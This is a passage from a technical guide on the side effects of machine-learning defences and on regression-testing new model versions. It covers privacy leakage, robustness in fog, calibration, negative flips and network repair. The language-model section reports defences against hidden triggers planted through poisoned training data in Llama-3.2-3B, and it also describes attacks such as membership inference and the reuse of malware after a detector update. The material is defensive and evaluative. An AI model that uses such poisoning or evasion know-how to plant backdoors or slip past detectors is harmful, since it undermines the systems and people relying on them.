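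However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that one of the strongest attacks loses much of its apparent power if developers use standard measures against overfitting, which do not reduce accuracy. The records the attack flagged as most vulnerable also changed from run to run, so it is better at ranking records by risk than at identifying the few most vulnerable. The network in the 2019 experiment overfitted badly, and a newer one trained on far more pictures may reveal less about its training data, but a defender can only find out by running the test.

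Besides membership, a network can leak what its training pictures looked like. Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct the typical appearance of a class, such as one person's face. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, measured several defences against these attacks and found that the networks that leaked least were also the easiest to fool with adversarial examples. Each point of leakage removed went with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the size of the adversarial change. They then reversed adversarial training, so that a face recogniser learned to rely on fragile features, and the share of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. This is good evidence that features a person could recognise, which adversarial training favours, make reconstruction easier.

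### Fog, blur and noise

Images can degrade without an attack. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 kinds of natural damage at five severities. The table gives accuracies for an undefended network, an adversarially trained one, and one trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of ordinary image changes during training.

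| Pictures | Undefended | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Contrast change | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average of all 15 kinds of damage | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by almost four percentage points but lowered accuracy in fog by more than 17. A second summary score, the mean corruption error, divides the defended network's error on each kind of damage by the undefended network's error, then averages the ratios. The ratio is about 2.7 for fog (27.4 to 10.0) and about 0.5 for shot noise. The mean over all 15 kinds of damage is 1.08, so by this score adversarial training made the network slightly worse, even though average accuracy rose. Neither average shows how the network performs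 in a particular condition such as fog, so users who depend on that condition need the separate figures.

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by the scale of the image features that each corruption changes. Noise mostly disturbs fine detail, while fog and low contrast change broad areas of light and dark. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, so it improves accuracy on noisy images but reduces it on foggy or low-contrast ones. When they added random noise only at the broadest scales, the undefended network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one.

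Scale is only part of the explanation, because training on random noise with the same mix of scales as fog reduced accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. The best defended CIFAR-10 networks now have clean accuracy more than six points higher than the network in this experiment, so their losses in fog may differ too. AutoAugment did better on almost every kind of damage, but these tests did not include adversarial attacks, so it is not a substitute for a defence.

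### Spurious cues

A spurious cue is something that usually appears with a class but doesn't define it, such as grass behind cows. A network that relies on the grass will fail on a cow at the beach. Adversarial training stops networks from using fragile features, but it doesn't necessarily discourage this kind of shortcut. A green background is a robust feature because tiny changes to the image can't easily erase it.

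*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) added an artificial colour or lighting cue to CIFAR-10 pictures. The more closely the cue matched the label in training, the higher the robust accuracy on test pictures that also had the cue. High robust accuracy can therefore come partly from a shortcut that will not be there when the model is deployed.

A defender can test for this by cutting objects out of their pictures and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The background gap is accuracy with backgrounds from the same class minus accuracy with random ones. In the 2022 experiments, this gap was larger under attack than on clean images. The effect of adversarial training on spurious cues may depend on the training's strength. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports cases at small perturbation budgets where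 the expected harm did not occur, so the background gap is worth measuring at the budget the defender uses.

### Calibration of confidence

Many systems act on a network's confidence as well as its answer, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a person. A network is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ test inputs into groups $B_1,\dots,B_m$ by confidence and averages the mismatch:

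$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_j)-\text{confidence}(B_j)\big|$$

Suppose a network has 90% confidence on half of its inputs and is right on 98% of them. On the other half it has 70% confidence and is right on 62%. Its expected calibration error is 8 points, but comparing its average confidence with its accuracy would not reveal this, because both are 80%.

If standard adversarial training smooths out real differences between pictures, as Pang and colleagues argue, it may make a network too cautious on clear pictures and too confident on ambiguous ones. The common repair, temperature scaling, divides all the output scores by one constant, which raises or lowers confidence on every input. It could not fix the network in the example, which needs more confidence on one half of its inputs and less on the other. A defender should therefore check calibration within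 each group as well as overall, on both clean and attacked inputs.

### Better transfer and clearer gradients

Some side effects are improvements. In transfer learning, developers adapt a network trained on a large dataset, such as ImageNet, to a new task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), Salman, Ilyas and colleagues compared defended and undefended ImageNet networks on 12 such tasks. When they froze the network and trained only a new final layer, the defended networks had higher average accuracy on all 12, although they were less accurate on ImageNet itself. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy was 95.5% with a defended network and 81.3% with an undefended one.

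The mean gain over the 12 tasks was about 5 points, but under 3 without CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. When Salman and colleagues retrained all the weights for each new task, which usually works better, the mean gain was only about 0.8 points, and three tasks showed no gain. They picked the best perturbation budget for each task, and for most tasks it was about a tenth of the best budget for CIFAR-10. The network that transfers best may therefore not be robust enough to serve as a defence.

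Defended networks are also easier to interpret. The gradient of an undefended network with respect to its input usually looks like noise, while that of a defended one tends to follow visible shapes. Salman and colleagues cite earlier work that approximately reconstructed images from a defended network's internal representations of them. Yin and colleagues suggest that the gradients look meaningful because they are concentrated in broad patterns. But clearer gradients can also help an attacker reconstruct training data.

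### Predicting side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed how defences of many kinds affect risks they were not designed for, and traced the effects to two causes. One is overfitting, which they measure as the difference between accuracy on training data and on test data. The other is memorisation, which concerns single records. A network has memorised record $i$ of a training set $S$ if it gets that record right only because it trained on it:

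$$\text{mem}(i)=P\big[f_{S}(x_i)=y_i\big]-P\big[f_{S\setminus i}(x_i)=y_i\big]$$

Here $f_S$ is a network trained on all of $S$, and $f_{S\setminus i}$ is one trained without record $i$. A value near 1 means the network has memorised the record.

Duddu and colleagues list factors that influence overfitting and memorisation, such as the size of the network and how differently it responds to training data and new data. For each factor, they record whether a given defence raises or lowers it, and whether a given risk rises or falls as the factor increases. If the two directions match, the defence should increase the risk. For example, adversarial training makes responses to training data and new data easier to tell apart, which makes membership inference more effective. The framework therefore predicts the leak that Song and colleagues measured. If several factors imply opposite effects on the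 risk, an expert has to judge which matters most.

Fitting known results is easy, so Duddu and colleagues also made two new predictions and tested them on census records. The first was that training a network to treat demographic groups alike would make it harder to reconstruct people's data from its outputs, but only if the records had few attributes. The attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 with 10 attributes, but did not change significantly with 20 or 30.

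The second prediction was that publishing explanations of a network's answers would reveal the make-up of its training data, such as the proportion of women. It also held. With 15 attributes, attackers could tell a training set with 50% women from one with 10% women in 65% to 81% of cases, depending on the type of explanation. As predicted, they did worse with more attributes and better with a larger network.

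Both predictions held, including the details about when the effects would shrink. But two successful tests, neither involving adversarial training, are modest support for a framework meant to cover dozens of interactions. Duddu and colleagues chose these two interactions because they already had the code. The fairness training also cut accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%, so the outputs may have revealed less only because they were less informative.

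A further doubt is that memorisation may explain reconstruction badly, even if it explains membership inference well. Torp and colleagues found that an attacker could still reconstruct faces when more than 97% of the pixels in each picture were withheld in training, so the network could not have memorised them. When they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels, which forces it to memorise, reconstruction failed. This second result is weaker evidence, because a class with shuffled labels contains many different people and has no single face to recover.

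### Measuring interactions and combining defences

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring such effects directly. Its attacks, defences and metrics cover eight risks to security, privacy and fairness and share the same interface, so a developer can apply one defence and then measure the other risks.

Waheed and colleagues used it to test whether adversarial training makes a person's race or sex easier to infer from a network's outputs, a question the 2023 framework had left open. Two factors in the framework had suggested that inference would become harder. On census data, the attacker's accuracy instead rose by about two points for both attributes, which they treat as negligible. On face photographs, it rose for race at some budgets and fell slightly for sex. The defended face networks were not very robust, so the question is still open.

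Another test covered model theft, in which an attacker trains a copy of a network on the network's answers. On face photographs, stronger adversarial training raised the agreement between copy and original from 88% to nearly 100%. But the share of those matching answers that were correct fell from 84% to 66%, because the original network had become less accurate.

A system may need several defences at once, and one can cancel another. For example, owners sometimes hide marked examples in a network's training data as a watermark, to prove later that a copy is theirs, and adversarial training can weaken the network's response to those marks. Under a common rule, two defences are compatible if they act at different stages, such as before and during training. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, add a check on whether the later defence removes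 something the earlier one depends on. On 30 previously untried combinations, their method had a balanced accuracy of 86%, against 36% for the simple rule and 50% for guessing. The method quickly rules out bad combinations, but it does not predict damage to functions such as vision in fog.

### Safeguards on language models

Waheed and colleagues extended their library to Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion weights, which they adapted to classify the sentiment of short texts. Without a defence, it was 95.8% accurate. A filter that removes suspicious words to block hidden triggers planted in the training data lowered accuracy by roughly two points and cut the success of such triggers from almost 100% to about 8%. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training record, lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points at a loose setting and 7.6 at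 a strict one.

The private training was not designed to stop planted triggers, but at the strict setting it cut their success rate from 98.9% to 2.0% when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. When 5% was poisoned, the triggers still worked 98.6% of the time. Testing at only one of these levels would have been misleading, so a defender should measure side effects at several attack strengths.

A classification test doesn't show whether a safeguard on a chat assistant refuses harmless requests or needs extra computation for every reply. To measure refusals, a developer can run the same harmless requests with and without the safeguard and count the additional refusals. Here too, a small average change can include a large change for some users. If 2% of harmless requests are about chemistry and the safeguard refuses a fifth of those, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points,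 but a chemistry teacher would find the assistant much less useful. The developer should therefore count refusals separately for each subject and language.

### A worked test matrix

A defender can collect these tests in a table and set the largest acceptable loss for each before seeing any results, so that no one relaxes the limits because the average looks good. Each limit should be larger than the noise in its test, because with ten classes and 15 kinds of damage, a few small losses will appear by chance.

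The limits below are examples that would suit a general image classifier trained partly on personal data. The results come from the experiments above, which used several different networks, so they show how to fill in the matrix but don't evaluate any single product. The last three rows apply to language models.

| Function | Metric | Acceptable loss | Undefended | Defended | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
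| Accuracy in every class | Highest clean error of any class | 5 points | 11.3% (cat) | 34.8% (cat) | Fail |
| Equal protection | Worst class's robust accuracy compared with the average | 10 points below average | Not applicable | 17.3%, average 43.6% | Fail |
| Equal service to groups | Clean and robust accuracy for each demographic group | 2 points more than the average loss | To measure | To measure | Open |
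| Privacy of training data | Attacker's advantage in membership inference; members found at 1% false alarms | 5 points; 1 point | 14.9%; to measure | 51.3%; to measure | Fail |
| Vision in bad conditions | Accuracy for each kind of damage | 5 points on any kind | 90.0% (fog) | 72.6% (fog) | Fail |
| Independence from background | Background gap, clean and under attack | 2 points wider | To measure | To measure | Open |
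| Reliable confidence | Expected calibration error | 2 points | To measure | To measure | Open |
| Transfer to a new task | Accuracy with a new final layer | None | 81.3% | 95.5% | Pass |
| Language model: task performance | Accuracy on the intended task | 2 points | 95.8% | 88.1% (strict private training) | Fail |
| Language model: helpfulness | Extra refusals of harmless requests, by subject | 0.5 points overall, 2 in any subject | To measure | To measure | Open |
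| Language model: running cost | Extra computation per reply | 10% | To measure | To measure | Open |

If a defence fails a row, the defender may be able to repair the fault or choose a weaker setting. In the first row, giving more weight to the worst class would reduce its error to about 22.5%, a large improvement but still twice the undefended figure and outside the limit. More varied training pictures might help in fog. Any repair changes weights throughout the network, so the defender has to rerun the test in every row, including those that passed.

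## Regression-testing each new version

A network that passes every row of the test matrix can still fail on inputs that the previous version handled. Suppose the old version of a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 920. The new version may have fixed 20 errors and introduced none, or fixed 70 and introduced 50 that users have never seen before. Its accuracy is 92% either way. Software engineers call such new errors regressions, and they rerun old tests on every release to catch them.

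### Negative flips

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an unaltered input a negative flip if the old version classified it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such inputs in a test set of $N$:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i\ \text{ and }\ \hat y_i^{\text{new}}\neq y_i\big]$$

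Here $y_i$ is the correct label, $\hat y_i$ is a version's answer, and the bracket equals 1 when both conditions hold. A positive flip is an old error that the new version corrects. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy can change little even when many answers flip in each direction.

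Flip rates from different papers are not always comparable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of inputs the old version got right, not by the total number of inputs. The 50 broken pictures above are 5% of the test set but 5.6% of the 900 pictures the old version got right.

Negative flips occur even if nobody changes the design or the data. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If the flips were equally common in both directions, replacing one network with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the pictures, all of which the old network had classified correctly. When they trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, twice, 6.44% of the pictures were negative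 flips.

Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised accuracy from 69.76% to 74.15% and produced 4.89% negative flips, fewer than retraining the small network did. A flip rate of a few percent is therefore not evidence that a particular change did harm. To find out whether it did, a developer needs to retrain the old version with a different random seed and count the resulting flips for comparison. The new errors inconvenience users whatever their cause.

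More recent systems behave similarly. Sheng and Lu studied updates to open-weight language models with seven to nine billion weights. In each of five updates that raised average accuracy, the new version failed on 10 to 17 programming problems, from a set of 164, that the old one had solved.

### Entanglement

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, explains that a machine-learning model mixes its input signals together, so a change in one can change how the model uses all the others. The paper calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The principle applies equally to training settings, the choice of data and the rule for when to stop training.

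Entanglement also extends to the programs around a model. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that has learned to compensate for an input signal that was always slightly wrong, so correcting the signal makes the model worse. A defended classifier can cause the same trouble. Suppose another program sends every picture with less than 70% confidence to a person. If adversarial training lowers the network's confidence, that person's workload grows even though the 70% rule hasn't changed.

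Sculley and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately on each slice of the data, and warn about "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. Their paper has no controlled experiments, but one would expect entanglement to produce flips like those Yan and colleagues measured. A developer can't use the size or purpose of a change to decide which old tests to skip.

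### Robustness negative flips

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, extended the idea to attacks. A robustness negative flip is an input on which no attack succeeded against the old version but one succeeds against the new. Over $m$ test inputs, the rate is

$$\text{RNF}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x'_j)=y_j\ \text{ and }\ \hat y^{\text{new}}(x''_j)\neq y_j\big]$$

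where $x'_j$ is the altered input that an attack produces against the old version, and $x''_j$ is the one it produces against the new version.

Measuring this requires a new attack on every input for each version. An attack such as PGD follows the target network's gradient, so it exploits that network's weaknesses. Testing the new version only on the saved pictures $x'_j$ would show whether it resists attacks on its predecessor, but could miss the new version's own weaknesses.

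Testers also have to use equally strong attacks on the old and new versions. If a weak attack missed an adversarial example in the old version and a stronger attack finds it in the new one, the test records a flip even though nothing got worse. Whenever testers improve an attack, they need to rerun it on the old version too.

Angioni and colleagues took seven defended CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and labelled them M1 to M7, from least to most robust. They attacked each with 50 steps of an improved form of PGD on the same 2,000 test images, at a budget of 8/255. Robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) ranged from 44.15% for M1 to 36.70% for M7. They treated every ordered pair of networks as an update.

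In 21 of the 42 pairs, the new network was more robust on average than the old one. Even in these updates, between 2.5% and 6.3% of the pictures were robustness negative flips, with a mean of 4.4%. Replacing M1 with M7 lowered robust error by 7.45 points but also made 3.25% of the pictures breakable.

Tests on unaltered pictures would have missed almost all of these failures. In the updates that Angioni and colleagues examined in detail, at most about 0.03% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were classified correctly by the old version under every attack but misclassified by the new version without any attack.

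The seven networks came out between 2019 and 2022. Today's best networks are much more robust and may have different flip rates. In the 2025 journal version, Angioni and colleagues added four updates from one ImageNet network to another, with flip rates of 2.1% to 2.9%. Neither version includes a network retrained with a different seed, so we don't know how many flips come from randomness in training.

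### The update from M3 to M5

Replacing M3 with M5 looks like a modest improvement. Clean error falls from 14.66% to 12.89%, and robust error from 41.55% to 40.65%. The 0.90-point fall in robust error is the difference between two much larger numbers. An attack now succeeds on 6.30% of the pictures that M3 protected, and fails on 7.20% that M3 did not protect. In pictures:

| | M5 resists | M5 fails | Total |
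|---|---|---|---|
| M3 resists | 1,043 | 126 | 1,169 |
| M3 fails | 144 | 687 | 831 |
| Total | 1,187 | 813 | 2,000 |

The update loses 126 pictures and gains 144, so 270 pictures change status to produce a net gain of 18. About one in nine of the pictures that M3 protected is now open to attack. (The journal version renames the networks C1 to C7 but keeps the CIFAR-10 figures. Its entry for the reverse update, from M5 to M3, is 7.25%, which is one picture more than the subtraction gives.)

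### Positive-congruent training

If developers still have the old version, they can train the new one to agree with it where it was right. Yan and colleagues' method, positive-congruent training, minimises

$$\sum_i\Big[L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,w_i\cdot\tfrac12\big\|f(x_i)-f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big\|^2\Big],\qquad w_i=\alpha+\beta\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\text{old}}=y_i\big]$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the new network's list of class scores and $f_{\text{old}}(x_i)$ is the old one's. For each training picture, the algorithm first runs the old network, whose weights stay fixed, and checks whether its answer is correct. It then computes the ordinary loss of the new network and adds a penalty for differing from the old scores. The new network's weights move in the direction that lowers the total. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=5$, the penalty counts six times as much on a picture that the old network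 got right as on one it got wrong.

For the ResNet-18 trained twice, this penalty cut negative flips from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%. The weights need tuning, because with $\beta=20$ negative flips rose to 6.94%. Restricting the penalty to pictures that the old network got right also worked poorly, with 5.25% flips at $\beta=1$. Yan and colleagues argue that the new network must be trained on the old one's behaviour on all pictures to learn it.

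A new network that copies the old one's behaviour everywhere also copies its mistakes. In the update from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the method lowered negative flips (new errors) from 4.89% to 2.92%, but it also lowered positive flips (corrected errors) from 9.28% to 6.63%, so the accuracy gain shrank from 4.39 to 3.71 points. This trade-off may suit a product whose users rely on stable answers, but not one that needs its old faults fixed.

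In the ResNet-18 experiment, averaging the scores of 16 networks in each version gave the fewest flips (1.70%) and lowered the error rate, but every prediction then takes 16 times as much computation.

### Robustness-congruent adversarial training

Positive-congruent training uses only unaltered pictures, so it can greatly reduce a network's robustness. Angioni and colleagues applied it to the update from M2 to M5, starting from M5's weights. Compared with installing M5 unchanged, negative flips fell from 3.27% to 1.12% and clean error from 12.89% to 5.35%. But robust error rose from 40.65% to 84.05%, and robustness negative flips from 5.25% to 40.35%. A team that tested only unaltered pictures would have missed this loss of robustness and approved the new version.

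Their own method, robustness-congruent adversarial training, combines the penalty with adversarial training:

$$\min_f\sum_i\max_{x'_i}\Big[\gamma L\big(y_i,f(x'_i)\big)+\alpha D\big(f,f_{\text{src}}\big)+\beta\,\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y^{\text{old}}(x'_i)=y_i\big]D\big(f,f_{\text{old}}\big)\Big]$$

$D$ is half the squared distance between two networks' scores on the altered picture $x'_i$, and the three weights add up to 1. The source network $f_{\text{src}}$ is the more robust replacement that the developer wants to install. Training starts from a copy of it and leaves both the source and the old network unchanged.

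Training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attack increases the whole bracketed expression and the weight update then decreases it. To save computation, Angioni and colleagues used a single attack step from a random start. The $\gamma$ term rewards correct answers, the $\alpha$ term keeps the network close to the robust source, and the $\beta$ term pulls it towards the old network wherever the old network classifies the altered picture correctly.

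They chose the weights that gave the lowest sum of negative flips and robustness negative flips on validation pictures. They also tested an intermediate method, positive-congruent adversarial training, which applies Yan and colleagues' penalty to altered pictures and has no source term. The table shows the average change in percentage points over ten CIFAR-10 updates, compared with simply installing the new network. Negative numbers are improvements.

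| Training method | Clean error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-congruent | −4.62 | −1.58 | +15.14 | +11.05 |
| Positive-congruent adversarial | −2.59 | −1.12 | +4.38 | +2.16 |
| Robustness-congruent adversarial | −1.62 | −1.00 | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Robustness-congruent training is clearly the best of the three at preserving robustness, but it hardly reduces robustness negative flips. It lowers them by 0.18 points on average, which is fewer than four pictures in 2,000, and the journal version reports a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for a single flip rate. The method reduced robustness flips in seven of the ten updates, but raised them from 4.00% to 5.00% in the update from M6 to M7. In the update from M3 to M5, it cut lost pictures from 126 to 120. Its one-point reduction in ordinary negative flips is more convincing.

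The ImageNet results look better. Robustness flips fell in all four updates, by an average of 0.57 points according to the individual results, though the journal version's summary gives 0.66. Some of this drop may come from additional training, because Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on 36,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set but installed the comparison networks without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the same pictures without the $\beta$ term would show how much the old network's guidance contributes. In two of the four updates, the intermediate method had fewer robustness flips than robustness-congruent training.

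Angioni and colleagues also prove that, with a limit on flips, the learned network still approaches the best one within that limit as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The error shrinks at the usual rate of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem assumes that training solves its optimisation problem exactly, and it doesn't guarantee that the best network within the limit is as accurate as the best one without it.

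### Margin-preserving training

Adding classes to a classifier is especially likely to cause negative flips. A network that has just learned "dog" may start to mistake some cats for dogs. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026; released November 2025) tries to prevent this by protecting each old class's margin. The margin is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score.

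During training, their method adds a constant $k$ to the score of every new class. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat", an old class, and 4 for "dog", a new one. With $k=1.5$, the dog score counts as 5.5 in the loss, so training pushes the network to raise the cat score further above the dog score. The network keeps this wider gap when it is used without the constant. The constant alone would make the network worse at the new classes, so the method also applies Yan and colleagues' penalty twice, once towards the old network and once towards a separate network trained on all the classes in the ordinary way.

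Ricci and colleagues trained an old ResNet-18 on half the classes and a new one on all of them. On ImageNet, negative flips fell from 9.15% to 6.02%, while the error rate over all classes rose from 32.88% to 34.12%. A variant with a different measure of distance between outputs did better overall, with 6.09% flips and a 32.76% error rate. On CIFAR-100, flips fell from 14.04% to 9.26%, and overall error also fell slightly. The extra network adds a full training run.

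All of these tests used unaltered pictures. A small change to a picture may move the scores a long way, so a large margin between scores doesn't ensure that an attacker needs a large change. A defender who uses this method still has to test the resulting model against attacks.

### A procedure for each release

Since no training method removes flips, the defender has to look for them. The first step is to freeze a test set that nobody uses for training or for choosing settings. It should contain a random sample of ordinary inputs and, separately, the critical cases: past incidents, inputs the network must never get wrong, and examples from each important group of users. If developers repeatedly choose versions by their score on this set, they will gradually fit the network to it, so it helps to keep a second set that they rarely use.

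The tester then stores each version's result on every input, because overall accuracies don't show which results changed. The record should include the answer on the unaltered input, the outcome of each attack, any altered input that caused an error, and the random seed. A developer can then compare a new version with any earlier one. Comparing each version only with the previous one would miss a slow decline. If each of four updates caused failures on a different 2% of inputs and corrected others, a user who switched from the original version to the latest would find new failures on 8% of inputs.

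Each new version needs its own adaptive attacks. It saves time to first test the new version on the adversarial images that fooled earlier ones, because one success is enough to show that an input is vulnerable. The new attacks can then focus on the remaining inputs.

Systems with random outputs need repeated runs even without an attacker. Cacioli (*Beyond the Mean*, 2026) asked two versions of the language model Llama the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Comparing single answers missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had reliably changed, and 25% of the changes it flagged were not reliable. These percentages are rough, because Cacioli applies one estimate of noise to every question and counts a difference of two answers in ten as reliable. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, a difference that large would appear by chance in about half of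 all comparisons. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the success rate on such a question has changed, though they would reveal a fall from nine correct answers to two.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a standard way to decide whether one version is better overall when both have faced the same inputs. It ignores the inputs on which the versions agree. If $b$ inputs are lost and $c$ are gained, the statistic is

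$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the two versions were equally good, each picture on which they differ would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The update from M3 to M5 loses $b=126$ pictures and gains $c=144$, so the statistic is $18^2/270=1.2$. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 27% of the time, so the 2,000 pictures don't establish that M5 is more robust than M3. Replacing M5 with M7 loses 99 pictures and gains 178, which gives a statistic of 22.5 and leaves almost no doubt that M7 is more robust than M5.

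Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. With M3 and M5 tested on the same 2,000 pictures, the standard error of the difference in robust accuracy is about 0.8 points, compared with about 1.6 if each had been tested on a different random sample of that size. Using more pictures also helps. If the same proportions held for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, the statistic would be 6.0, and the probability of so large a difference by chance would be about 1.4%. When only a couple of dozen inputs change, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

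An update can pass McNemar's test and still be unsafe. If the new version misclassifies 500 inputs that the old one got right and corrects 500 others, the statistic is zero, so the flip rate needs a separate limit. The test also compares only two particular trained networks, so it can't show that M5's training method is better than M3's. A second network trained with M5's method might do worse. To compare the methods, a developer has to train several networks with each and check whether the advantage persists.

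### Counting the attack runs

Testing $V$ versions under $T$ threat models with $S$ random seeds takes $V\times T\times S$ runs, each of which attacks the whole test set once. The seeds matter because many attacks start from a random point, and an input counts as safe only if every run fails on it.

| Task, with four threat models and three attack seeds | Attack runs |
|---|---|
| Compare five versions | 60 |
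| Add a sixth version | 12 |
| Improve the attack for one threat model and rerun it on all six versions | 18 |
| Compare five versions, with three trained copies of each | 180 |

A tester who has stored the attack results can compare more pairs of versions without running more attacks. Angioni and colleagues needed only seven runs to test all 42 of their updates. But more pairs require more statistical tests, and five versions form ten pairs, or 40 comparisons under four threat models. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of those would look significant even if all the versions were equally robust, so the tester should use a stricter threshold.

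The computation is manageable for small networks. A 50-step attack on 2,000 pictures computes 100,000 gradients, about as many as two passes through CIFAR-10's training set. Sixty runs take roughly as much computation as one ordinary training run of 100 to 120 passes. AutoAttack takes more, and every run takes more on a large network. Designing an adaptive attack for each new defence is additional work, and may take an expert longer than all the runs.

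### Limits for critical cases

An average flip rate is a poor measure of the damage when attackers can choose their inputs. Ghiani and colleagues found that updates to Android malware detectors made them miss up to 3–6% of the malware they had previously detected. Adding positive-congruent training cut this by up to half. *MADAR* (2025) describes how criminals could exploit this by redistributing old malware, unchanged or slightly modified, after an update stops a detector from recognizing it. An attacker with a collection of old malware can try every item and keep using the ones that go undetected.

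The defender should therefore set separate flip-rate limits for ordinary inputs and critical cases before testing. The limit for ordinary inputs might be the flip rate from retraining the old version, and the limit for critical cases might be zero. Finding no flips is weak evidence if there are few cases. If none of 300 randomly chosen critical cases flips, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. With 3,000 cases, that upper bound falls to about 0.1%.

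If a new version exceeds a limit, the developer can retrain it with another seed, try an edit confined to the chosen failures, or keep the old version running for the inputs most at risk. Sheng and Lu tested the last option by sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old language model. In three example updates, the better of two warning signals caught between 29% and 40% of the negative flips. But the old model also gave wrong answers to some requests that the new one would have got right, and only one of the three updates showed a clear net gain. That gain was 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems, and Sheng and Lu had picked the warning signal after seeing the results.

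## Repairing specific failures without retraining the whole network

If a new version fails on a few known inputs, the developer may not want to retrain it, because retraining causes new negative flips. Local repair is meant to correct a given list of failures without changing anything else. It needs far less data and computation than retraining, and it can work when the original training data are private or lost.

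Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, judge a repair by three measures. Efficacy is the share of inputs listed for repair that the repaired network gets right. Generalization is the rise in accuracy on similar inputs outside the list. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on unrelated inputs. Suppose a repair corrects all 100 listed pictures of digits in fog, raises accuracy on other foggy digits from 20% to 60%, and lowers accuracy on clear digits from 96% to 93%. Its efficacy is 100%, its generalization is 40 points and its drawdown is 3 points.

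### Provable repair as a linear program

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method finds the smallest change to one layer that corrects every listed input, or proves that no change to that layer can. The search is difficult because many networks contain units that output zero when their input is negative, so changing a weight can switch a unit on or off as well as alter the size of its output. The method therefore makes two copies of the network. The first never changes and determines which units are on. The developer edits only the second, whose output is then a linear function of the weights in any one layer, so a standard solver for linear programs can find the smallest edit that meets a list of conditions.

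In one of their examples, a tiny network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The developer wants the first output to lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. If $a$ and $b$ are the changes to two of the weights, the conditions are

$$-1\le -0.5-0.5a\le -0.8,\qquad -0.2\le -1-1.5a+1.5b\le 0$$

The first condition requires $a$ to be at least 0.6. That change alone would move the second output from −1 to −1.9, further from its target, so $b$ must also change to offset this. The solution with the smallest total change is $a=0.6$ and $b\approx1.13$, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. For a classifier, the conditions require the correct class to score higher than every other class.

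The method can also cover a whole line or plane of inputs. Within a region where the same units stay on, the network's output is linear, so if the conditions hold at the region's corners, they hold everywhere inside it. Sotoudeh and Thakur used this to repair a digit classifier on lines that run from a clear image of a digit to a foggy image of the same digit, covering every amount of fog in between.

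| Network | Repaired inputs | Generalization | Drawdown | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, nine ImageNet classes | 752 difficult photographs | Not measured | 5.3 points | 8.5 minutes |
| Digit classifier, middle layer edited | 100 lines from clear to foggy | 42.9 points | 2.4 points | 11 minutes |
| Digit classifier, last layer edited | The same 100 lines | 46.0 points | 5.9 points | 18 seconds |
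| Aircraft collision avoidance | 10 planes of flight situations | 94.7 points | 0 | 21 seconds |

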